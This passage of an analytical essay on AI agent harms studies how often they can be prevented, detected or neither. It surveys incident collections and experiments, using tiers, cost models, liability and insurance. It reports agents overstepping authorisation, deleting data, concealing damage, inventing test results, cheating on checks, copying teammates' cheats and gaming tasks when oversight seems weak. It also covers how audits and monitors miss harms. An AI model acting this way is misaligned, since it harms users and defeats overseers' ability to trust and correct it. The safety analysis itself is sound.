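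Identifying a root cause doesn't show that a control would have worked, though. The label "unchecked authority" implies by definition that a limit was missing, but it doesn't establish that the agent would have remained useful with that limit in place. The wrong target can also be something the agent needs access to. Denying access to the live database protects it, but doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong one of two folders it is supposed to tidy. In another incident, an agent managing a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger about $441,000. A spending cap would have stopped that transfer, but it would have let through the same mistake at a hundredth of the size.

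So some of the 44 incidents probably belong in the second tier, and some of the other 28 probably belong in the first, since limits can also stop harm from malicious tools or planted instructions. The 61% is therefore a central estimate, not a minimum or maximum. ROGUE-AI's experiments tested controls on a mixture of realised harms and demonstrated attacks, so their success rates can't replace the missing test of controls on these 72 incidents.

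Uncertain labels widen the range further. A second labelling gave a different root cause for 17 of the 72 incidents. The share would fall to 38% if all 17 moved out of the two access-and-authority groups, and rise to 85% if all 17 moved in. Both extremes are unlikely, because an incident that moves from "wrong target" to "unchecked authority" leaves the total unchanged.

The shares depend even more on which incidents are counted than on how they are labelled. Across all 199 qualifying incidents, wrong targets and unchecked authority account for only 52, or 26%, because planted instructions dominate the attacks that researchers demonstrate. Counting demonstrated weaknesses together with realised harm would therefore cut the 61% by more than half. The mix is also changing quickly. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 of 63 (21%) in 2025 to 77 of 136 (57%) in the first ten months of 2026.

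These are also shares of incidents, while the tiers classify harms, and one incident can include harms from more than one tier, as the Replit incident did. ROGUE-AI gives each incident a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. Counting individual harms would probably put a larger share in the second tier, because agents often omit or deny the damage in their final message.

### What people could still do once an agent went wrong

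The second collection has more information about detection and repair. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, a similar public catalogue. They searched by product name, by the repositories' "agentic" tag and by words in the titles. They also excluded failures that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They rated 242 incidents as high in autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

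Four of their twelve types of failure concern what people could do about the harm:

| What went wrong | Incidents out of 242 | Share | An example, with its tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 38 | 16% | Lovable's exposed records (first) |
| People saw the failure but had no time to prevent its effect | 54 | 22% | PocketOS's deleted database (first) |
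| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 17 | 7% | Yue's inbox (first) |
| Those affected could not get an effective repair | 20 | 8% | The gym waitlist (first) |

All four examples belong in the first tier, so these rows can't be read as tiers. The rows describe what people could do with the controls they had, whereas the first tier depends on what a better limit would have done.

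The rows can also overlap, because one incident can involve several types of failure. The four counts add up to 129, but the number of separate incidents could be from 54, if the largest group contains all the others, to 129, if none overlap. Between 22% and 53% of the high-autonomy incidents therefore involved at least one of these problems.

The figure for failed repair is the most relevant to the tiers, because it gives a rough idea of how many harms should be marked "irreparable". If the coding is right, at least 8% of these incidents left somebody without an effective repair. The true share may be higher, since the repositories don't record whether anyone could undo the outcome. But some of the coded cases, such as the waitlist, may have been repairable.

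The percentages describe the contents of two repositories, and Wang and colleagues say their counts should not be used to estimate how common each failure is. The corpus covers a decade of very different technology. Its high-autonomy cases include a driver who relied on Tesla's Autopilot, which is not an agent in the sense of a language model that calls tools.

### What the Agent Incident Registry leaves blank

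The third collection, the Agent Incident Registry, has the fields needed to classify harms by tier, but most of the facts are missing. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and has a field for whether a safeguard held or failed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't contain that information.

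A gap of that size makes any bound useless. Suppose k of the 97 records with an answer show that a safeguard failed. The share of all 487 events in which one failed then lies between

k / 487 and (k + 390) / 487

This range is 80 percentage points wide whatever k is. There is good reason to doubt that the 390 records that lack this information resemble the other 97, because people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information on whether outcomes were reversible, and none in any record on what an agent's tools could access.

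In the registry, the share of records involving realised harm can depend strongly on who publishes them. Of the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since its authors' employer sells security products for agents.

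Other collections lack information needed to judge whether a limit is usable. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents in which agents escaped their operators' control. For nine of them, the reports don't show whether the agent could have completed its task by a permitted route. If it could not, a limit that blocked the forbidden route would also have blocked the task, and the harm might not belong in the first tier. The reports also omit how many forbidden attempts the agent made before one succeeded and how many a control had blocked.

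Records of legitimate work that a limit stopped are even scarcer, because incident catalogues record harm. The private log behind *Agent Mesh* is an exception. In 12 of its 147 incidents, the control layer blocked correct work. One check rejected 16 changes across four services because they used a standard way of writing code that the software's own documentation recommends. *Agent Mesh* calls this the characteristic failure of such a layer. If other systems resemble this one, public records understate how much legitimate work limits block.

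### Why the third tier is missing from the records

All three collections are built from reports, so they can include a third-tier harm only if an accident, a confession or an unusually expensive investigation reveals it. Without such discoveries, the tier's recorded share is zero, however common these harms are.

The same selection can distort the other two tiers. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harms in a year: 300 in the first tier, 400 in the second and 300 in the third. Deletions make good news stories, so suppose also that one in five first-tier harms becomes public, compared with one in twenty second-tier harms. The records will then contain 60 first-tier harms, 20 second-tier harms and none from the third tier. The first tier makes up 75% of the records but 30% of the harms. These numbers are invented, but records plausibly overstate the first tier's share.

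More generally, let f be the fraction of all harms that reach the records, and p the first tier's share of the recorded ones. The first tier's share of all harms then lies between

pf and pf + (1 − f)

and the third tier's share can be anything from almost zero to about 1 − f. With p = 61% and half of all harms on record, the first tier holds between 31% and 81% of them. If only a tenth are on record, it holds between 6% and 96%. Nobody knows f.

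Private records suggest that f is small, at least for minor failures. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) analyses a log in which one user of AI coding agents recorded 118 failures, nearly all within six weeks of September and October 2026. ROGUE-AI's search of the whole public record found 199 incidents in 22 months. The comparison is loose, because ROGUE-AI includes only incidents that involved harm or a successful attack, and many of the logged failures probably did little damage.

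The two sources also differ in their mix of failures. In 20 of the 118 failures in the user's log (17%), an agent stated a wrong fact. False statements were the root cause of only 6 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents (3%). Many of these false statements belong in the second tier, like the invented test results in the Replit case. If other users' experience is similar, public catalogues understate that tier considerably. But one person's log is weak evidence, and the two sources have different rules for what to include.

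Some harms are missing from a count only because they are not yet public. An OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government health portals on June 18, 2026. The company detected this 54 days later, on August 11, but the public did not learn of it until September 24, so no search of public sources could have found the incident before then.

### Estimating the incidents that the records miss

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Capture-recapture* applies the same reasoning to two lists of incidents. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the lists, m the number of incidents on both, and N the unknown total. The second list contains a fraction m/n₁ of the incidents on the first. If it contains the same fraction of all incidents, then n₂/N = m/n₁, and so

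N = n₁n₂ / m

To check how far their two repositories overlap, Wang and colleagues compared incidents with the word "agent" in the title. The AIAAIC repository had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and 6 were in both, which makes 30 different incidents. With these counts, the formula gives a total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. On this estimate, about 23 incidents of the same kind are in neither repository. A common correction for small samples lowers the total to 50, with a 95% range from the 30 already recorded to about 72.

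The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because both repositories rely on press coverage and a famous incident tends to enter both. Suppose there are 100 incidents. Each of 20 famous ones has an 80% chance of entering each repository, and each of 80 obscure ones has a 10% chance. On average, each list will have 24 incidents, and 13.6 will be on both. The formula then gives a total of about 42, less than half the true number.

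The estimate of 53 also depends on the two lists covering the same period and on the comparison including every shared incident. If one repository used "agent" in the title and the other used "bot" or a product name, the comparison may have missed a match, which would make 53 too high. Because there are only 6 shared incidents, one more match would lower the estimate to 46.

Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 repository records that their search had passed over and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 228 qualifying incidents, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 330, so their 695 incidents are about three quarters of the qualifying incidents in the repositories. All 23 fitted the existing types of failure, so the list of types is probably more complete than the counts.

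Both estimates cover only incidents that somebody reported or could have reported. A harm that nobody can find cannot enter either list, so it affects none of the three numbers in the formula. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that one cannot tell from their 115 duplicate candidates how many events were never disclosed or found.

### When finding nothing is informative

A deployer with no recorded cases of a harm can still estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs. If an agent completes n independent tasks, each with a chance q of causing the harm, the chance of no harm is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. If the deployer would have noticed every such harm, then recording none in 1,000 tasks shows with 95% confidence that the harm occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks.

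The calculation changes if the audit can miss the harm. Let s be the chance that the audit finds it when it occurs. The chance of a finding on any one task is then qs, and the upper limit on q becomes about

3 / (ns)

For 1,000 tasks without a finding, this gives:

| Chance that the audit finds the harm | Upper limit on how often it occurs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% of tasks |
| 10% | 3% of tasks |
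| 1% | 30% of tasks |
| 0% | No limit |

ROGUE-AI's tests come close to the first row, because its program checks for one specified harm and should rarely miss it. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore treat runs without harm as evidence. They calculate that the harm rate is at most about 20% if no harm occurs in 15 runs, and at most about 11% if none occurs in 30. These limits apply only to the specified harm in that rebuild, not to other damage that the program doesn't check for.

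Perez's study found no unstoppable cases among 1,213 incidents, and this result has the same weakness on a larger scale. By the formula, the share of unstoppable cases would be at most about 0.25% if the incidents were a random sample and the coding were correct. But that limit applies only to incidents that reach a public database, and s is zero for harms that never reach one.

Planted faults can also give an estimate of s. Wu tried 16 destructive scenarios on the agent system described earlier: 10 repeated known incidents and 6 probed suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after the blind-spot tests had led to new checks. The final score is therefore little help in estimating s for faults that nobody has thought of planting.

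For some harms, planting examples would only confirm that s is zero. The engineering firm could plant a hundred costly refusals in its calendar agent's log, and the auditor would pick out none of them, except by luck. The firm therefore can't use clean audits, however many it has, to set an upper limit on the number of orders it has lost.

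## What still reduces the harms that no outside control reaches

Gates check acts that an agent has proposed, and audits examine acts it has already carried out. An agent that attempts fewer harmful acts causes less harm in all three tiers. The difference is largest in the third tier, where nothing else stops or reveals the act.

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and it takes 2,000 actions. Without a usable gate, these lead to 20 harms on average. With a gate that misses a tenth of the harmful actions, they lead to two. Replacing the agent with one that attempts half as many harmful actions prevents ten harms without the gate and one with it.

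*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* separates the same two factors. The chance e that an agent oversteps its limits at a given attempt is

e = a · b

where a is the chance that the agent tries and b is the chance that its surroundings let the act take effect. In 20 of the 22 incidents reviewed there, the surroundings allowed the effect. In 13, the agent continued instead of stopping, and another 5 reports don't mention whether it stopped.

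Stopping matters especially when a task has no permitted solution, as in 6 of the 22 incidents. Let g be the chance that the agent gives up or asks for help at a given attempt. If both chances stay constant and nothing else ends the run, the chance that the agent eventually oversteps is

e / (e + g)

If e is 2% and g is 1%, this is 67%. Raising g to 10% reduces it to 17%, although the agent is no less likely to overstep on any one attempt.

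A deployer can raise g by giving the agent an accepted way to stop. In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that the review cites, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Letting agents flag a task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%. This helps only if the agent notices something is wrong, and the engineering firm's calendar agent had no reason to flag the meeting it declined.

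### Warnings that name the hazard

An agent's inclination depends on both its model and what it reads while it works. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this by changing one element at a time in their rebuilt incidents. For each model, they used only the 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had already caused harm in at least two of three runs, so the harm rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Change to the rebuilt incident | Harmful runs, from the lowest model to the highest |
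|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full note states that the tests drop the production database. With notes of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. The neutral notes were equally long, so the content made the difference and not the interruption. Naming the consequence mattered a great deal, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of runs when the note stated only the hazard. Repeating the rule did much less, as Lemkin's experience with his typed freeze would suggest. (The last three rows cover only rebuilds that had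 a rule or a safe method, so they are less comparable with the others.)

The researchers also looked for the cause of each failure. They returned to the first harmful step in 208 harmful runs and had the same model choose again five times under each change. In 118 of these runs, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task called for the harmful step (63 runs) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 runs), and some runs had both.

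In another 42 runs, the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. It repeated the harm in at least four of five tries, and no change, including a warning just before the step, cut the rate of harm by half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of the 42 runs, so warnings are likely to help less with those two models.

Warnings have a more basic limit in the third tier, because somebody has to know about a hazard before they can warn the agent about it. A deployer who knows that the tests wipe live data would do better to separate the databases than to write a warning. Nobody at the engineering firm knew about the customer's order, so nobody could have warned the agent about it. The firm could easily add a general note that declining a meeting may lose it an order, but the experiment tested specific warnings about real hazards. A general warning would be irrelevant to most requests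 and might lead the agent to accept too many meetings.

### How much the choice of model matters

In ROGUE-AI, differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates, which suggests that choosing a more careful model does little to reduce harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, seems to suggest the opposite. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

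Part of the conflict comes from misreading the 2%, which is a share of variation. It is small because the rebuilds differed so much. All five models caused harm in 18 of them, and none did in 51. But averaged over all the rebuilds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 33% of runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 18%, so replacing the first with the second would have avoided nearly half of the harm.

The two tests also measure different behaviour. ROGUE-AI identifies a cause for 118 harmful runs. In 94 of them, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard, either of which can happen to an honest agent. Cheating depends more on what an agent does once it has found a shortcut. The closest equivalent in ROGUE-AI is seeing the hazard and acting anyway, which explains none of GPT-5.6-luna's 34 harmful runs but 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49.

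The two behaviours are not sharply distinct, however. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report the deletion. This would fit easily among ROGUE-AI's incidents.

Finally, the two studies tested different models. Gray Swan tested 20, and ROGUE-AI's five include neither the top nor the bottom model in that ranking. Wang, Alam and colleagues later ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the rebuilds. It caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same rebuilds. So a newer model can be better at avoiding ordinary hazards too, though the difference is much smaller than the gap in cheating.

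The two results are compatible. Choosing a model matters most for harms that involve knowingly cutting corners, such as skipping a check that nobody will repeat. It matters less for a harm like the lost order, because the customer's reason wasn't in the records for any model to read.

### Whether a low rate carries over

A deployer who picks a model for its low cheating rate assumes that the rate will hold in a different setting. Small differences in the rankings mean little because the measured rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1%. The gap between rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but it concerns only one kind of misconduct. Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest at resisting planted instructions.

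The task can also matter more than the model's general reputation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Newer models are also not always more restrained. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

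Agents can also pick up cheating from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% copied it, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A deployer with several agents should therefore remove a cheat from the shared record as well as rejecting it.

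Researchers can measure cheating only where they can detect it, so they cannot measure it in third-tier cases. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. If other models are similar, a test with a capable grader is a poor guide to how they behave when nobody can check their work.

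### Agents that exceed their authority

Cheating is only a small part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, which is roughly doing more than the user wanted, and 6% as reward hacking, which means cheating a task's checks. Nobody verified the reports, but they suggest that measuring only cheating would miss much of what goes wrong.

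*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and at least one act that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The test environment did not block unauthorised acts, so the results describe what agents do without a hard limit.

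Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rates for the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%, a much narrower spread than Gray Swan's. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Completed runs were about as likely as runs overall to include an unauthorised act (19.1%). The surrounding software also affected the rate, with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authority in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

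These rates measure overstepping, whether or not it caused harm. More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden act did no direct damage, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change. The true rate of overstepping could be higher, because the researchers counted only the acts they had listed beforehand.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which busy people will not always do. Asking is particularly useful in the third tier because the user's answer may contain a fact that isn't in any log.

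### Narrowing the task and limiting each action

A deployer can also give the agent fewer chances to do harm, but this can cost more than it saves. The purchasing agent that wastes $5 on each of 5,000 orders a year loses the firm $25,000, in amounts too small for it to detect. Returning every order to a human buyer would avoid that loss but cost $30 an order, or $150,000 a year.

Giving only some orders back to the buyer may be worthwhile. Suppose the 250 largest orders account for half of the loss, or $50 per order. Giving those back would cost $7,500 and save up to $12,500. The firm can't measure these losses, so it would be guessing that larger orders carry larger losses, which is reasonable but may be wrong.

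Narrowing what an agent decides doesn't improve the decisions it keeps, and it moves the others to people, who also make mistakes. If the research foundation lets its agent reject only proposals that break a written rule, experts have to read the rest. They may reject the same unusual idea that the agent would have rejected, and the foundation would be no more likely to discover the mistake.

A cap on the size of each action is an ordinary hard limit, but here it makes an undetected harm smaller instead of preventing it. If the purchasing agent can spend at most $2,000 on an order, no single bad order can waste more than that, even if nobody ever recognises it as bad. The cap has no effect on the $5 losses, which are far below it, and it can't limit a harm with no amount attached. For example, declining a meeting is the same action whether the customer wanted to chat or to place a large order.

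Deployers can cap the number of attempts as well. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task properly and a 1% chance of overstepping. The chance that it oversteps within five attempts is

0.5 · (1 − 0.98⁵)

or about 4.8%. With a sixth attempt it rises to 5.7%, so a deployer who tolerates 5% should stop the agent after five. The cap also ends runs that would have succeeded later. And the calculation assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, which may not hold if the agent knows how many attempts remain.

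### Redesigning the work

Changing an agent's surroundings can remove the temptation to overstep, which a rule often fails to do. In the incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, agents with impossible tasks had found one another on an improvised message board. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated that first step with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key that their task required. When a configuration line listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also differed in other ways, so it shows that the rule failed to stop those agents, but not that it made posting more likely.

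Redesign can also move a harm into another tier. The engineering firm could require its agent to ask what a meeting is about before declining it. A gate could then hold any refusal where the answer mentions an order, which would make the loss of that order preventable. If the customer doesn't reply or gives a vague answer, the firm can still lose the order without knowing.

The property manager could send builders a copy of anything the agent says about their work. The builder in the earlier example could then explain that the manager had caused the delay, which would make the harm detectable and perhaps repairable. However, the agent's references would probably become less frank. For purchases, the firm could fix the quality and delivery date in advance, so that offers differ only in price and a gate can require the cheapest. The firm would then miss good offers that don't fit the specification.

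These changes depend on somebody having thought of the harm first, and they can create new harms. A calendar that records why customers want to meet contains more confidential information that an agent could leak. For some third-tier harms, there is also nothing to redesign. The foundation can change who reads the proposals and in what order, but its experts would still disagree about which proposals deserved the money.

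## Whether to deploy an agent when some of its harms have no control

A careful model, a narrower task and redesigned work can all reduce third-tier harm, but the deployer can't see how much of it remains. Somebody still has to decide whether to run the agent. The argument for restraint has three premises:

1. The deployment has third-tier harms.
2. Controls do not reduce the expected loss from these harms, and nobody can measure it while the agent is in use.
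3. Nobody should run such an activity unless its benefit exceeds a defensible upper bound on that loss.

If all three are true, a deployer who cannot defend such a bound should not deploy the agent. All three are open to objections, which are easier to weigh with figures for what each tier costs.

### The expected loss by tier

Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the number of harms an agent would cause in the first, second and third tiers without controls, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the average cost of each. Let b be the miss rate of the limits, a the share of second-tier harms that audits find, and r the share of the loss that the owner recovers once an audit has found a harm. The expected loss that remains is

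n₁c₁b + n₂c₂(1 − ar) + n₃c₃

The last term contains no control. With invented numbers for 100,000 tasks, the formula gives:

| Tier | Harms | Cost of each | Loss before controls | Effect of controls | Loss after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 | Limits stop 95% | $5,000 |
| Second | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | Audits find 80% and recover half the loss from those | $30,000 |
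| Third | 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Total | 32 | | $550,000 | | $435,000 |

Third-tier harms make up 6% of the harms before controls but 92% of the loss that remains after them. Making the limits perfect and recovering every dollar through audits would save only another $35,000, whereas a model that caused one third-tier harm instead of two would save $200,000.

The 92% figure depends almost entirely on the invented cost of $200,000. If third-tier harms cost $5,000 each, like the others, they would account for $10,000 of the $45,000 in remaining losses, or 22%. They make up more than half of the remaining losses only if each costs more than $17,500.

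Large losses tend to leave traces, which is a reason to doubt the higher figure. A firm will notice $200,000 missing from its bank account, but not an order it never received. Small losses can also add up to a large total. For example, $5 wasted on each of 80,000 tasks comes to $400,000.

The formula leaves out the expense of the controls and the legitimate work they block. It also leaves out the repeat harms that audits prevent, so it understates the value of audits.

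### Which deployments have third-tier harms

An agent that sorts photos in a copied folder probably won't cause any significant harm that can be neither prevented nor detected, since its owner can look at the result and go back to the originals. An agent that declines meetings, talks about local builders or rejects research proposals probably will cause some harm of this kind. Incident records can't show whether a particular deployment will, so the deployer has to go through the kinds of decision the agent will make and ask, for each, what missing fact could make it wrong and whether anyone would ever learn that fact.

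The existence of third-tier harms is not by itself a reason to hold back an agent, because every activity has harms that nobody finds. A new receptionist or a change in opening hours can also lose a customer who never explains why. A case against deployment has to show that the expected loss is large enough to matter compared with the benefit. For the engineering firm's calendar agent, that depends on how often it turns away people who might have placed an order.

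### Estimating the loss before deployment

Gates and audits don't reduce the loss, but other controls can, such as a better model or a narrower task. A deployer probably can't measure the loss in use but can estimate it beforehand by simulation. A tester writes the customer's hidden reason into a simulated request, runs the agent and counts how often it declines a customer who had an order to place. This estimates the rate of loss, but it isn't an audit because it doesn't find the real orders that the agent will lose.

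A tester needs many simulated tasks to show that a harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs in at most two of every 100,000 tasks, the tester must run 150,000 tasks without seeing it once. An agent that causes the harm at a tenth of that rate would still fail this test about a quarter of the time.

The result also covers only the harms that the tester thought of, and only as far as the simulated customers behave like real ones.

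Developers have much more data than a typical deployer, but they also find rigorous estimates difficult. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them equally rigorous for AI. Training a frontier model is a much broader problem than deciding whether a calendar agent should decline meetings, so a deployer with one narrow task may be able to make a better case than a developer can make for a model in general.

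### Comparing the benefit with an upper bound

Suppose the agent in the table is worth $5 a task after running costs, or $500,000 over 100,000 tasks. The expected loss is $435,000, so deploying it gains $65,000 on average. If it causes three third-tier harms instead of two, the loss rises to $635,000 and deploying it loses $135,000. The deployer would see the same logs and the same discovered harms in both cases.

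At $10 a task, the benefit is $1 million, and the deployment breaks even at about 4.8 third-tier harms. A run of about 62,000 simulated tasks with no third-tier harms would be enough to show that the rate is below break-even, if the simulation is accurate and the estimated cost per harm is right.

The usual objection to requiring an upper bound is that it is too strict, because people normally act on their best estimate. A firm opening a new office can't bound everything that might go wrong, and few would advise against opening it for that reason.

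The stricter rule is easier to defend for third-tier harm because experience doesn't correct a deployer's estimate of it. A deployer who underestimates how many deletions an agent will cause soon finds out and can change the configuration, but one who underestimates how many orders it will lose can go on losing them for years. However, a firm that wrongly rejects an agent doesn't find out either. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a radiology agent that compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions, which leaves the radiologist time for more patients. If a hospital rejects that agent out of caution, nobody can identify the patients who would have been scanned earlier.

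Not deploying an agent therefore also harms people without anyone detecting it, so an upper bound on the harm of deploying should be reported alongside an estimate of the harm of not deploying. The case for the strict rule is strongest when the possible loss is ruinous or falls on people who gain nothing from the agent. Wang and colleagues found high-autonomy incidents that harmed people who had never used the agent. A benefit of $10 a task to the property manager doesn't compensate the builder whose reputation suffers.

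A deployer can often roughly bound an agent's harm by looking at what depends on its decisions, even without knowing how often it errs. Suppose the engineering firm earns $300,000 a year from customers who book meetings, and the agent saves $20,000 a year in staff time. Lost orders from those customers can't cost more than $300,000 a year, but that is fifteen times the saving, so the bound doesn't help the firm defend using the agent. If people handle any refusal of a customer and the agent handles everything else, the bound on orders lost through the agent's refusals is close to zero. The agent will save less than $20,000, but the firm can defend using it.

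There are usually options between deploying an agent fully and not deploying it at all, though current products can make it look as if there are none. Wang and colleagues observe that people who use agents for long tasks often have to choose between reviewing every step and reading a report at the end. They argue that users need controls between the two.

### Human employees and copies of one model

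Employees cause third-tier harms too, so the decision to deploy should take into account the difference between the agent's rate of such harms and theirs. A secretary could have declined the same meeting for the same reason. If people doing the 100,000 tasks would also have caused two $200,000 harms, those harms are no reason to prefer people to the agent.

This serious objection defeats any version of the argument that compares an agent with perfection, but it doesn't show that the rates are equal. The secretary might have remembered that this customer only calls about large orders, which no calendar records, while the agent might have answered at midnight, when the secretary was asleep. Nobody can count the lost orders in either case, so the comparison has to rely on judgement or on simulations that give both the same requests.

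The usual reply to the objection is that copies of one model make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 clerks each place 1,000 orders, and each clerk independently has a 2% chance of having a habit that wastes $5 an order. On average, two clerks have the habit and the firm loses $10,000. The chance of losing more than $30,000 is below 1%. Now suppose one agent places all 100,000 orders and has the same 2% chance of having the habit. The average loss is still $10,000, but the firm now has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $500,000.

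The agent is much worse for a firm that needs an upper bound on its losses, but no different for a firm that acts on average losses. The reply therefore supports restraint only when combined with the premise about upper bounds, or when the larger loss would do disproportionate damage, for instance by bankrupting the firm.

Using copies of one model also makes it harder to detect a fault by comparison. If one clerk wasted $40 an order, the firm could notice by comparing that clerk with the others, but copies of an agent would all share the habit. Once somebody finds the fault, though, one correction can fix every copy, which is quicker than retraining clerks.

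An error can also do more harm when many agents share it. When one foundation's experts reject an unusual proposal, its author can try another foundation, where different people may like it. If every foundation shortlists with the same model, they may all reject the proposal for the same reason. Shavit and colleagues list correlated failures among the indirect effects of widespread agents. One foundation can't prevent this by testing its own agent, because the damage depends on which models the others use.

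Apart from correlation, scale can also add harm. Agents are cheap, so firms may use them for decisions that nobody made before, such as how to reply to each unsolicited offer. Since humans weren't making these decisions, there are no human errors to subtract from the agent's, and all of its third-tier harm is additional.

### What liability and insurance can do

Liability gives deployers a reason to take care by making them pay for harm to others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree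 on basic practices for each party, so people can tell who failed to follow them.

In the cheesecake case, the user at least discovers the ticket. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, considers harms whose injurers may escape a lawsuit. It compares liability, which works after a harm, with safety regulation, which works before it. Liability tends to be better when private parties know more than the regulator about the risks of their activity, and it usually costs less to administer because courts deal only with harms that happen. Regulation tends to be better when injurers couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, or when they would often escape suit. They may escape because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only years later or is hard to trace to its cause.

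Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and would prevent one $200,000 harm to an outsider. A deployer who is certain to pay for the harm will take the precaution. If there is only a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected liability is $20,000, and a deployer who cares only about money will not. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, another economist, proposed in 1998 that courts correct for this by multiplying damages. If p is the chance that the injurer has to pay and h is the harm, damages should be

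h / p

If the chance of being held liable were 10%, the court would award $2 million, and the expected liability would again be $200,000. But victims of third-tier harms don't know there is anything to sue over. The chance of liability is therefore practically zero, and no multiplier can bring the expected liability up to $200,000.

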